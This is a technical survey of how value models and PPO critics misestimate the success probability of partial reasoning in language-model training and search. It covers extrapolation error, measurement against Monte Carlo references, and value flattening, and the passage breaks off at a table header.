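# Errors of value models on unfamiliar reasoning paths in language-model training and search

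## Value models in language-model reasoning and the error known from deep reinforcement learning

A language model writes its solution to a mathematics problem in steps, most of which come long before there is an answer to check. A value model is a network that reads the unfinished solution and estimates how likely it is to end correctly. In training, developers use these estimates to help decide which steps to credit for a success or blame for a failure. In search, where a program explores several partial solutions to one problem, they use the estimates to choose which solutions to continue.

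Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error in games and robot simulations, has a known problem with learned values. A network can give a high value to an action it has no data on, and the agent then pursues that action. Whether this failure also occurs in language models depends on where value models get their data and how programs use their scores.

### Text generation as a decision process

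Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to text in the usual way. The state is the prefix, which consists of the problem and everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, a word or a fragment of one. Each action leads to exactly one next state, the prefix with that token added. The policy is the language model, which defines a probability distribution over continuations. The reward is 0 at every token before the last, when a checker returns 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Search methods often treat a whole reasoning step, such as a line of algebra, as one action.

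The value of a prefix, V(s), is the expected reward if the policy continues from there. With a single reward of 0 or 1 and no discount for delay, the value is the probability that the continuation succeeds (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *TPPO*). If the policy would finish correctly three times in ten, the value is 0.3.

A value therefore depends on the policy as well as the prefix. A strong model may have a value of 0.9 at a point where a weak one has 0.2, and the value changes as training changes the policy. Value also differs from whether the steps so far are correct. A partial solution with no mistakes can have a low value because the policy rarely gets the next step right, and the value can stay high after a small mistake if the policy usually notices and fixes it.

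Deep reinforcement learning often needs a separate function, Q(s, a), for the value of taking action a in state s, because the next state is not known in advance. In text generation it is known, because each action adds to the existing prefix. The value of any action before the final token therefore equals the value of the prefix it produces, so an unfamiliar prefix is the counterpart of a robot's untried action.

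### Critics, outcome value models and process reward models

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses. A checker or a reward model (a network that grades complete responses) scores them, and the algorithm then changes the policy by a small, capped amount. PPO trains a value model, the critic, alongside the policy. Developers usually start the critic from a copy of the fine-tuned language model or from a reward model, and give it an output that produces one number instead of a next word. For every prefix of every response from the current policy, training moves the critic's prediction towards the reward which that response earned. All prefixes of one response can therefore have the same target, 0 or 1. The critic learns intermediate values only because many responses contain similar text but earn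 different rewards.

A critic adds substantially to the memory needed for training. PPO training on human preferences holds four models in memory at once: the policy, a reference model that anchors it, the reward model and the critic (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Simpler methods such as GRPO drop the critic and compare each response's reward with the average reward for a group of responses to the same problem.

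An outcome value model (OVM) learns from similar labels, but outside the training loop of the policy. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a generator write many solutions to each training question, marked each solution 1 or 0 by its final answer, and copied the mark to every prefix. They then showed that the squared error is smallest when the score of a prefix x equals

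(sampled solutions that pass through x and end correctly) ÷ (sampled solutions that pass through x),

which is an estimate of its value. The proof covers only prefixes that occur in the sample. Long solutions seldom repeat one another word for word, so after the first steps most prefixes will occur once and the fraction will be 0 or 1. Any more graded score there has to come from the network's generalization across similar text.

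A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step. Its training labels come either from people who mark steps right or wrong or from continuations sampled after each step, and the meaning of the score depends on which labels are used. Yu and colleagues do not count a model of step correctness as a value model, because it judges the steps already written and ignores whether the policy can go on to reach a correct answer. They accept that such models have done better at judging complete solutions, but they prefer a value model for deciding which partial solution to continue. Labels from sampled continuations bring a PRM closer to a value model for the policy that wrote the continuations.

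### Advantage, lambda and the choice between prefixes

Training assigns credit to a step using its advantage, which is how much better the step is than the policy's average continuation from the same prefix. For text, the advantage of a step before the final token is the change in value it causes. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8 has an advantage of 0.5. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

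Nobody knows the true values, so PPO substitutes the critic's predictions, and someone has to decide how far to rely on them. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, turned this decision into one adjustable parameter, λ (lambda). Their estimator starts from the one-step error of the critic,

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

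which is the reward at step t plus the change in the prediction. It then adds up these errors until the end of the response, with weights that shrink (the discount factor is left out here, since language-model training normally sets it to 1):

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the first term remains, and before the last token the estimate depends only on two critic predictions. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus V(sₜ).

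The choice of λ can reverse the sign of an update. Suppose the critic scores a prefix 0.6, the next token raises the score to 0.9, and the response ends with a wrong answer. With λ = 0, the token's advantage is +0.3 and PPO makes it more likely. With λ = 1, the advantage is −0.6 and PPO makes it less likely. If the 0.9 was a mistake, only the λ = 0 update is affected by it. Schulman and colleagues show that λ = 1 gives an unbiased but high-variance gradient however poor the critic is, while a lower λ introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate. Values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best in their simulated-robot experiments.

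Such a setting is less moderate than it looks when responses are long. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe 0.95 as the usual default and point out that the final reward then loses 5 per cent of its remaining weight with every token it travels back. A hundred tokens before the end, about 0.6 per cent of that weight is left, and the rest of the estimate comes from the critic.

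PPO uses λ a second time, in the critic's training target. If that λ is 1, the target is the observed reward, while a lower value mixes in the critic's existing predictions for later prefixes, which is called bootstrapping. Yuan and colleagues recommend λ = 1 for the critic and suggest 0.95 for the policy, and *VAPO* (2025) also uses λ = 1 for the critic. Schulman and colleagues had tried both kinds of target on their robots and noticed no difference in performance. The argument for λ = 1 in language models therefore depends on their distinguishing features, very long sequences with a single reward at the end.

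Yuan and colleagues go too far when they write that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy's gradient. Their derivation removes the subtracted term V(sₜ), but the critic's predictions for later prefixes stay in the formula whenever the policy's λ is below 1. An inaccurate critic then biases the update, so the condition given by Schulman and colleagues still applies.

Search uses the scores more directly. In the beam search of Yu and colleagues, the generator writes several candidate next steps, the OVM scores each resulting prefix, and the search continues from the highest-scoring prefixes. On Game of 24, a puzzle in which the solver must combine four numbers to make 24, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 78.7 per cent accuracy with 20 candidates per step, compared with 11 per cent when the generator wrote one solution greedily and 11.7 per cent for a majority vote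 over 100 solutions. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, distinguish the use of scores in training from their use in search by how long the effect lasts. A training signal changes the model's parameters, whereas a search signal guides work on one problem without changing them.

### How learned values fail in deep reinforcement learning

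Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced one kind of failure to a single operation in Q-learning. That algorithm learns Q(s, a) by moving it towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′.

Even if the network's errors average out to zero across actions, the maximum of its estimates can still be too high on average, because taking the maximum favours actions with upward errors. For n actions of equal true value, with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that the maximum is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With errors of up to 0.1, the average excess is 0.067 for five actions and 0.090 for twenty. This is selection bias, the upward error in a score that was selected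 because it was the highest of several noisy ones. The bias is largest when all actions are equally good, and it vanishes when the best action's lead is too large for the errors to change which action scores highest.

A single excess of 0.067 would do little harm, but Q-learning copies it, slightly discounted, into the value of the preceding state, where it enters another maximum. For a path of 60 steps with five actions and a reward of 1 at the goal, Thrun and Schwartz found that errors above 0.0094 should prevent the algorithm from learning the best path. In their tests on a simulated robot, one type of network often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although no reward exceeded 1.

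The 60-step figure does not apply to text. It depends on discounting, which makes the values of neighbouring states so close that small errors can reorder them. Thrun and Schwartz expected the maximum to remain biased upward in undiscounted problems, but they did not expect their bounds on path length to hold there. They also assumed independent errors, but a network that scores twenty similar continuations of one prefix may well make similar errors on all of them.

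Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, studied agents that learn from a fixed log of someone else's behaviour. To compute its training targets, such an agent needs Q(s′, a′), the estimated value of the action a′ that it would itself take in the next state s′. If the log contains nothing similar to that state and action, the estimate is an extrapolation and can be arbitrarily wrong. They called this extrapolation error and listed two other causes. The log may contain the right actions too rarely for training to fit their values well, which can also happen with text. It may also misrepresent how likely each next state is, but this problem does not arise with text, because the current prefix and the text added to it fully determine the next prefix.

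Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate Q and another to output the action with the highest estimate. In the most informative test, two agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm, from identical data, but only one of them had collected the data by acting. The other agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the collecting agent stayed stable. An agent trained on a log of one million steps from a trained expert soon began choosing actions that the expert had not taken, and its value estimates also diverged. Even with a deliberately varied log of the same size, the estimates were unstable.

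Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation can produce estimates that are too low as easily as too high, and that the error becomes persistent overestimation only when the algorithm takes a maximum over those estimates. They also note that the error may help an agent that gathers its own data, because the agent tries the overrated action, observes a poor result, and lowers its estimate. An agent trained on a fixed log can't correct its estimate this way because it never gets to try the action.

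The problem does not seem limited to robots, whose joints accept a continuous range of forces, and may also arise with discrete choices, such as a language model's choice from a finite vocabulary. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested algorithms on Atari games, which have a small set of discrete moves, using logs from a single policy. Existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced their data, and the strongest performers had stable value estimates.

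### Four ingredients of the failure

Suppose state B offers two actions. The log contains only the first, which succeeds half the time, and the network correctly values it at 0.5. The second succeeds one time in ten, so its true value is 0.1, but the network extrapolates and scores it 0.9. State A comes just before B, so Q-learning trains A's value towards the highest score in B, which is 0.9, although the better action there is worth only 0.5. An agent that follows these values heads for B, takes the second action and usually fails. More training on the same log does not correct the 0.9, because the log contains no trials of the second action. Meanwhile, the error spreads from A to the states that lead to it.

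Four ingredients combine here, and removing any one of them limits the damage in its own way:

- Scoring inputs outside the data. With a few hundred trials of the second action in the log, its score would sit near 0.1.
- Selecting the maximum. If the target for A averaged over a policy that takes the second action once in a hundred times, it would be 0.504, against a true value of 0.496.
- Bootstrapping. If A learned from the rewards that the logged runs actually earned, its value would settle at 0.5 and the error would stay in B.
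- The absence of corrective experience. An agent free to try the second action would fail nine times in ten, and the score would fall with it.

The design of PPO and the design of search settle in advance which of these ingredients can occur.

| Ingredient | Q-learning on a fixed log | PPO, critic trained with λ = 1 | Beam search with a fixed value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores inputs outside the data | Yes | To some extent: new text from the current policy | Yes, to a degree that varies with the task |
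| Selects the maximum | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bootstraps | Yes | No | No |
| Lacks corrective experience | Yes | No | Usually |

In PPO, the current policy generates the responses, so the critic scores prefixes that the policy reaches. The policy samples each token and the critic evaluates it only afterwards, so PPO never takes a maximum over actions. Each round also produces new responses with observed outcomes, which provide evidence against the critic's estimate when it overrates a prefix that the policy keeps visiting.

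The critic is still exposed to some of this error. It scores each batch of responses before learning from it, so most long prefixes in the batch are new to it, even if they resemble older ones. Schulman and colleagues chose this order because fitting the critic first would add bias of its own. A policy λ below 1 also allows a slower effect similar to taking a maximum. If the critic overrates a certain kind of prefix, tokens that lead there get a positive advantage and the policy drifts towards them. The drift produces more responses of that kind, and the critic then learns from their failures. Whether this correction is faster than the drift can only be settled by measurement. A critic λ of 0.95 also brings back bootstrapping, but in a milder form than in Q-learning, because the predictions in the target are for prefixes that the policy wrote and no step searches for the highest-scoring alternative.

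Search selects the candidates with the highest scores. The value model's parameters normally stay fixed during search, so a prefix with a mistaken score of 0.9 keeps that score no matter how often it turns up. However, the policy samples the candidates, so search chooses among a few plausible continuations rather than all possible strings. Beam search also involves no training, so an error in one score does not spread to the scores of earlier prefixes.

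Monte Carlo tree search tries out continuations and passes the results back up a tree of prefixes. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many versions combine these results by averaging them or taking the maximum, so estimates feed into other estimates while the program works on a problem. Where the program extends continuations to an answer it can check, it passes back real outcomes too. Developers also train models on solutions that search has found. Unless a checker screens those solutions first, the next model can learn choices that were based on faulty scores.

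## How to measure a value model's error

The true value of a prefix is the average reward over everything the policy might write next, so one finished solution gives a poor estimate of it. This average is unusually easy to estimate for language models because a prefix is just text, and the policy can continue from it any number of times, whereas a robot can rarely return to an exact earlier state. Kazemnejad and colleagues use these repeated continuations to build a reference for judging value models, and most later tests follow the same procedure.

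### Monte Carlo values as a reference

1. Choose the prefixes by a rule fixed in advance, without looking at the value model's scores.
2. Sample K continuations of each prefix from the policy whose value is wanted.
3. Check the final answers and average the rewards. The result is the Monte Carlo value.
4. Subtract it from the value model's prediction.

If six of nine continuations end correctly, the Monte Carlo value is 0.67, and a prediction of 0.9 is too high by about 0.23.

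The policy in step 2 includes its sampling settings, so a fair test of a critic uses the settings under which it was trained. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 in training and 0.35 in testing (a lower temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely), so the same prefix can have two different values. The length limit can also change a prefix's value. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of responses hit the training limit of 5,120 tokens, but under 2 per cent hit the limit of 12,288 used for validation. If a response without an answer earns 0, many prefixes have a lower value under the shorter limit.

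A high Monte Carlo value does not show that the steps so far are correct, because the checker tests only the final answer. Two mistakes can cancel out, and a policy that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question has a value of 0.25 after any prefix. The Monte Carlo value is therefore the wrong reference for a PRM trained on human judgements of steps, unless someone wants to use the PRM's scores as values.

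Wang and colleagues show how much sampling a thorough measurement requires. They took 64 problems from the training set, had the policy write eight responses to each, and cut every response at nine points, from 10 to 90 per cent of its length. They then sampled 128 continuations from each prefix. For two training methods at five checkpoints each, this came to about 5.9 million continuations. The measurement would still miss a fall and recovery between two neighbouring points, and because it uses only training problems, it doesn't show the error on new ones.

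### How noisy the reference is

For a prefix with true value p, the standard error of the Monte Carlo value (its typical distance from p) is

√(p(1 − p)/K).

The standard error of the estimated success rate is largest when the true rate is 0.5, where it is about 0.17 for nine continuations and 0.03 for 256, the number Kazemnejad and colleagues used for their reference. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations. It is much smaller when the true rate is near 0 or 1, since almost all continuations end the same way.

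This affects any score that counts a prediction as correct if it is close enough to the reference. Kazemnejad and colleagues allowed a distance of 0.05. At p = 0.5, a perfect prediction would miss that limit more than one time in ten, even if the reference were estimated from 256 continuations. A prediction made by averaging nine continuations would always miss it where the reference is exactly 0.5, because the average must be a multiple of 1/9, and the nearest multiples are 0.44 and 0.56. The share of correct predictions therefore depends heavily on how many prefixes have values near 0 or 1.

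Credit for a step depends on the difference between two values, which is harder to measure. With separate continuations from each prefix, the noise of both enters the result:

standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/K + p₂(1 − p₂)/K).

When the values of two prefixes are both near 0.5, the standard error of the estimated difference between them is about 0.24 with nine continuations per prefix and 0.06 with 128. The true differences tend to be small. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a sample of competition problems barely changed the chance of success. Measuring a change of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025 takes 800 continuations from each prefix.

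A noisy reference also makes good critics look worse. If a critic always predicts the direction of a change correctly, but the Monte Carlo estimate has the direction right only 80 per cent of the time, the critic scores 80 per cent. Wang and colleagues therefore report results twice, once for all nonzero changes and once only for changes larger than their standard error. This filter uses only the Monte Carlo samples, so it doesn't favour either critic, but it's weak because about a third of pure noise would pass it.

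Examples picked for large changes in estimated value need more caution. Among 1,000 pairs of adjacent prefixes that all have a true value of exactly 0.5, an average of seven or eight pairs will show an apparent rise or fall of at least two-thirds when each prefix is estimated from nine continuations. In a figure made from those pairs, a critic that correctly predicts no change would appear to miss large changes. This is selection bias again, here in the Monte Carlo estimates used as the reference. In one figure in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), critic predictions stay flat while Monte Carlo values jump, but according to the caption, the responses were selected for large local changes in those values. With enough continuations, such a figure can establish that large errors occur, but not how common errors are or how large they usually are. The safest remedy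 is to pick the examples using one set of continuations and plot the values estimated from a fresh set.

Grouping prefixes by their Monte Carlo value causes a milder form of the same problem. Among prefixes where all nine continuations succeeded, some have a true value of 0.8 and got nine successes by chance. A perfect critic's predictions will look too low for this group, and too high for the group where all nine failed. Grouping prefixes by the critic's prediction avoids this.

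### What each measure can hide

The mean signed error is the average of prediction minus Monte Carlo value. A positive result means the value model overrates prefixes on average. The noise in the reference mostly cancels over many prefixes, so this measure needs few continuations per prefix. But the value model's overestimates and underestimates also cancel, so a model that is 0.4 too high on half the prefixes and 0.4 too low on the other half has a mean signed error of zero.

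The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. A perfect model can still score above zero. If the outcome is a single success or failure, a correct prediction of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) instead compares PRM scores with averages of eight continuations, which lowers that expected score to about 0.03. Brier scores are therefore not comparable between tests that average different numbers of continuations. A low score is also easy to get when a weak policy almost never succeeds, because a model that always predicts 0 will then do very well.

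Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed success rate:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin b) × |average prediction in b − success rate in b|.

As Park and colleagues note, a model that gives every prefix the dataset's average success rate has zero calibration error, even though it can't distinguish a good prefix from a hopeless one. Conversely, a model whose scores are all the square root of the true value is badly calibrated but ranks every prefix correctly, which is enough for beam search.

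Developers most often monitor a critic by its explained variance, for which *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) gives the standard formula:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V(s)) / Var(R).

Explained variance is 1 − Var(R − V(s)) / Var(R), where R is the observed reward and V(s) is the critic's prediction. A score of 1 means that the critic predicts every outcome perfectly, apart from any constant bias, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the average outcome. Scores can be far below zero, and the critic in *Unlocking the Critic* started at −32. Adding 0.3 to every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so explained variance doesn't measure constant bias.

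When PPO uses λ = 1, the advantage is R − V(s), so a critic with positive explained variance makes advantages less noisy than subtracting a constant would. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts training. But positive explained variance does not show that the critic can distinguish good steps in a response from bad ones.

In the following invented example, response A reaches the correct answer to an easy problem, and response B reaches a wrong answer to a hard one. The values come from enough continuations that their noise is negligible.

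| Prefix ends after | A: value | A: prediction | B: value | B: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Step 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Step 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Step 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The critic gives every prefix of A a higher score than any prefix of B. Its mean signed error is zero, its expected calibration error is zero with two bins split at 0.5, and its explained variance is 0.925. But within each response the critic ranks the four prefixes in reverse order, so it gets the direction of all six changes wrong.

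The true values would also have an explained variance of 0.925. The predictions in the table are the right numbers in the wrong order, and because each response has only one outcome, the order makes no difference to the formula. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* splits the squared error of a response into two parts that explain why:

average of (Vₜ − R)² = (V̄ − R)² + average of (Vₜ − V̄)²,

where V̄ is the critic's average prediction for that response. The first part measures how well the critic predicts the response's outcome. The second grows whenever predictions vary within the response, whether or not they vary correctly. Over many responses the true values still give the lowest expected error, but a single response always fits best with a flat line. To test the steps themselves, one can subtract each response's average from both the predictions and the Monte Carlo values before comparing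 them.

Real critics can also get a good overall score because of differences between problems. *Unlocking the Critic* reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. After 256 tokens, the AUC was 0.958, largely because the critic recognised which problems were hard. Among attempts at the same problem, the AUC was near 0.5, the level of guessing, and it rose to 0.84 after 4,096 tokens. Explained variance still had a correlation of 0.91 with same-problem AUC across nine checkpoints of that run. Explained variance may therefore be a useful sign of progress within one training run, though ranking whole attempts is easier than ranking steps.

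A more direct test of steps is whether the value model ranks the best of several options first. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five next steps from one prefix and checked whether the step with the highest prediction also had the highest Monte Carlo value. Random guessing would succeed one time in five. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) runs a similar test on prefixes from the same problem and the same position in the reasoning, and rescales the result to account for guessing.

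This test treats a choice that loses 0.01 in value the same as one that loses 0.5. If all five steps are equally good, noise in the reference determines which one counts as best, and even a perfect model would score no better than chance. It helps to also report how much value the choice lost, using fresh continuations for both the chosen step and the apparent best, and to run the same test on a second estimator. Kazemnejad and colleagues ran it on averages of nine continuations, which did far better than their critic, so ties can't fully explain the critic's poor result.

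The last measure is sign accuracy, the share of changes in value between neighbouring prefixes whose direction the critic predicts correctly. It is the closest measure to what credit assignment requires, but it ignores the size of the change. A critic that predicts a rise of 0.001 when the true rise is 0.4 is counted as correct. Noise in the reference also affects sign accuracy more than the other measures, because it depends on differences.

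Neighbouring prefixes of one response are not independent evidence, whichever measure is used. Wang and colleagues therefore resample whole responses, with all their prefixes, when they calculate confidence intervals. These intervals treat the 64 problems as fixed, so estimating how much a result might change with other problems would require resampling the problems too.

### How to tell distribution shift from other causes

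A critic that had too little training, or whose training favoured flat predictions, will be wrong even on familiar text, so a large error alone does not show that a prefix was unfamiliar. The baseline for comparison is the critic's error on new responses from the training policy to problems of the kind used in training. Only error above that baseline can be due to distribution shift, and four different changes could produce this excess error.

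| What changes | What to keep the same | What would point to this shift |
|---|---|---|
| The problems | The policy and its success rate | Larger errors on new problems than on equally hard familiar ones |
| The kinds of step | Problem, policy, position and value | Errors that grow with distance from the training data |
| The model that writes the prefix | Problem, completing model and value | Larger errors on the other model's prefixes |
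| The model that completes the prefix | The prefix itself | A changed value with an unchanged score |

New problems are often harder too. Park and colleagues treat MATH500, a set of competition problems, as familiar to their PRMs and AIME, a harder competition, as unfamiliar. One policy with 7 billion parameters solved 80 per cent of the MATH500 problems in a single attempt but only 9 per cent of the AIME problems. A value model that gave every problem a score of 0.8 would have almost no average error at the start of the MATH500 problems but would be about 0.7 too high on AIME, even if no unfamiliar wording or method had misled it. The overestimation that Park and colleagues report on AIME matters to anyone who uses the scores, but their comparison can't show how much of it comes from unfamiliar reasoning.

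Comparing prefixes of matched difficulty removes this ambiguity. For example, one can take prefixes from both sets with a Monte Carlo value of about 0.3 and compare the value model's scores for them. One should then measure the error with new continuations, not the ones used for matching, because the harder set will contribute many prefixes that reached 0.3 by luck and whose true values are lower.

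For new kinds of step, position in the response is an uncertain proxy for unfamiliarity. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that their critic's error grew towards the end of responses. They suggest that early steps resemble the training data while later ones are more varied, but they did not measure the resemblance. Later prefixes are also longer, and length can distort scores by itself. In *Unlocking the Critic*, longer responses got lower scores even among responses to the same problem with the same outcome (a correlation of −0.43).

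A better test is to plot error against distance from the training data, comparing prefixes of similar length, position and value. Distance could be measured between the value model's internal representation of a prefix and those of the nearest training prefixes, or by how improbable the text is under the policy that wrote the training data. If error still rises with distance, unfamiliarity becomes a much better explanation. A further check is to train one model on additional unfamiliar examples and a second on the same number of additional familiar ones. Without the second model, any improvement might come from the extra training alone.

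The last two shifts are easy to confuse because the same model usually both writes a prefix and completes it. Park and colleagues' tests did this, so switching language models changed both the prefixes and the completions. Separating the two shifts requires a crossed design, in which models A and B each write a set of prefixes and each complete both sets.

Suppose a PRM scores one of A's prefixes 0.7. If A succeeds from there nine times in ten and B only twice in ten, the score is 0.2 too low for A and 0.5 too high for B. The PRM's input is the same in both cases, so unfamiliar text can't explain the difference. As Park and colleagues observe, the PRM has no information about which model will continue. Training it on labels from the model that will complete the prefix could fix this error, but adding more varied prefixes to the training data would not.

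In PPO, the same policy writes and completes each prefix, and it changes at every update. *Unlocking the Critic* tests old critics on newer policies' responses, using nine critic checkpoints and responses from ten stages of the policy. Each outcome comes from the policy that wrote the response, so a drop in accuracy could mean either that the newer text is unfamiliar to the critic or that the newer policy succeeds more often from the same text. Having the old policy complete the new policy's prefixes would separate these two explanations.

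## What tests of PPO critics have found

A PPO critic can predict fairly well which responses will succeed but still be almost useless for identifying which steps helped. Kazemnejad and colleagues reported this in 2025, and several 2026 papers describe it in newer models. Researchers disagree about the cause. It may be poor generalization to unfamiliar text (the language-model version of extrapolation error) or a training objective that evens out the critic's predictions even on familiar text.

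### Good on outcomes, poor on steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeekMath 7B, an open mathematics model, on the competition problems of the MATH dataset. At every reasoning step they compared the critic's prediction with the average outcome of 256 continuations. To rule out an undertrained critic, they also measured its explained variance, which was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their models and datasets. They calculated this against Monte Carlo values instead of single outcomes, so the unexplained 10 to 30 per cent of the variance is almost entirely the critic's own error.

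A critic with an explained variance of 0.8 can still make large errors. Values between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, which occurs when half the prefixes are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail. In that case, an explained variance of 0.8 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.22. Most steps change the chance of success by much less than this, so the critic's errors can be much larger than the differences between steps.

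The results of the ranking test fit this interpretation. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance (one in five) at picking the best of five possible next steps, and it improved only slightly towards the end. Some of its errors were also far larger than the differences between steps. It often gave high scores to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low scores to prefixes from which the policy nearly always succeeded.

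Kazemnejad and colleagues also counted how many predictions fell within 0.05 of the reference. The critic's share started low and rose to 65 per cent, while the Monte Carlo estimates in their own method scored between 70 and 90 per cent throughout training. This gap is hard to interpret, because an average of nine continuations, the paper's default, has at most a 39 per cent chance of landing within 0.05 of any reference value between 0.05 and 0.95. For a reference of 0.6, the chance is about 25 per cent.

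The Monte Carlo estimates could therefore reach 70 per cent only if at least half of the tested prefixes had a reference within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and 90 per cent only if more than four-fifths did. Most of the test therefore concerned solutions that were already nearly certain to succeed or fail. Averaging nine continuations usually gives exactly the right value for such a prefix, whereas a network that gives 0.08 to a hopeless prefix is marked wrong, although so small an error does little harm. A critic could also score 65 per cent while missing nearly every prefix whose outcome was still open. The ranking test and the large errors at both extremes are better evidence against the critic than this percentage.

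The critic's error also grew towards the end of solutions, and the cause of this growth is disputed. The error of the Monte Carlo estimates shrank, because continuations agree more as the outcome becomes settled.

### Flat predictions and missed mistakes

Li and colleagues call this pattern value flattening. They used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a general language model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They then cut 64 evaluation responses at 19 intermediate positions and sampled between 128 and 256 continuations from each. The Monte Carlo values estimated from these continuations rose and fell by widely varying amounts between neighbouring positions, but the critic's predicted changes stayed close to zero. The standard error of a change in the Monte Carlo values is at most about 0.044, so sampling noise cannot account for large jumps.

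During training, the critic's average score for a response became a better predictor of whether the response succeeded, but a shrinking share of the variation in its predictions came from differences within responses. A developer who measured only how well the critic separated good responses from bad ones would have seen steady progress and missed this decline.

*Hista and Numca* (2026) suggests the problem extends beyond a single training run. Its benchmark takes prefixes of responses from several reasoning domains, cut at random positions, and compares predicted values with large-scale Monte Carlo estimates. The paper reports that PPO critics "regularly degenerate to a simplistic baseline" and offer no useful guidance about intermediate states.

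Wang and colleagues tested only whether the critic correctly predicts the direction in which value changes between neighbouring prefixes. In a PPO run with Qwen3-8B-Base, it was right 50.34 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint they tested and 45.91 per cent at the last. In one example, a response correctly derives sin²x = 0 and then claims that x = 0 is the only solution, although every multiple of π is a solution. The Monte Carlo value falls by 0.992 after this claim, but the critic's prediction rises by 0.036. In another example, a correct counting step raises the Monte Carlo value by 0.430, but the critic predicts a fall.

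With 128 continuations from each prefix, a fall of 0.992 means that 127 more continuations succeeded from the prefix before the false claim than from the prefix after it. The policy therefore almost always solved the problem from the earlier prefix, so it must rarely have made a mistake that ruined the solution. The same is true of any large fall from a high value, because the earlier value would have been lower if the policy often made such mistakes. So even though the critic trains on the policy's own responses, it gets few examples of the errors that would be most useful to detect.

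The drop below 50 per cent needs careful interpretation, because a critic can score well above or below 50 per cent without judging the steps at all. Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.9 and the next step settles the outcome. The value then rises to 1 in nine responses out of ten and falls to 0 in the other. The average change is zero, but a critic that always predicted a rise would be right 90 per cent of the time, and one that always predicted a fall only 10 per cent. A critic whose scores drift downward as a response gets longer could therefore do worse than guessing on problems that the policy usually solves.

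The set of tested changes also shifted during training. Of the 4,096 intervals between neighbouring prefixes, 2,765 had a nonzero Monte Carlo change at the first checkpoint and 1,991 at the last. The final score therefore comes from fewer and possibly harder intervals, which may explain some of the decline. But a critic that tracked values well should have scored far above 50 per cent at every checkpoint.

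*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) coloured each token of a solution by the critic's prediction. The score fell where the solver wrote that it had found a contradiction, turned to guessing or enumeration, or used up tokens without much progress. It did not fall at the earlier mistake that led to the contradiction. It rose where the solver wrote that a result was confirmed, but not at the steps that had produced it.

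Wu and colleagues attribute this to the critic's task, which is to predict the final outcome instead of judging the current step. That explains it only partly, because the true value falls at a mistake that usually leads to failure, even before the text mentions a problem. The value may hardly fall if the policy usually finds and repairs such mistakes. Telling these cases apart would take Monte Carlo values for the same solutions. Wu and colleagues present the observation as preliminary and give two sample solutions. The observation matches the example of sin²x = 0, where the critic missed a mistake that almost always led to failure.

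### How the training loss can flatten values

Li and colleagues trace the flat predictions to the critic's training target, which is the final reward R at every prefix of a response when λ = 1. The squared loss for a response then consists of a fit term and a variance term. To derive them, split each error at the response's average prediction, V̄:

Vₜ − R = (Vₜ − V̄) + (V̄ − R).

Squaring this gives a product term, 2(Vₜ − V̄)(V̄ − R), which averages to zero over the response because deviations from an average sum to zero. The average squared error is therefore the fit term, (V̄ − R)², plus the variance of the predictions within the response.

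The loss includes this variance in full, whether or not the true values vary, so Li and colleagues call it an implicit variance penalty.

The derivation is correct, but over many responses the true values, not flat predictions, still give the lowest expected loss, as Wang and colleagues prove. Suppose a problem's value is 0.5 before a decisive step. Half of the responses take a good step, which raises the value to 0.9, and half take a bad one, which lowers it to 0.1.

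| Predictions before and after the step | Fit term | Variance penalty | Expected loss |
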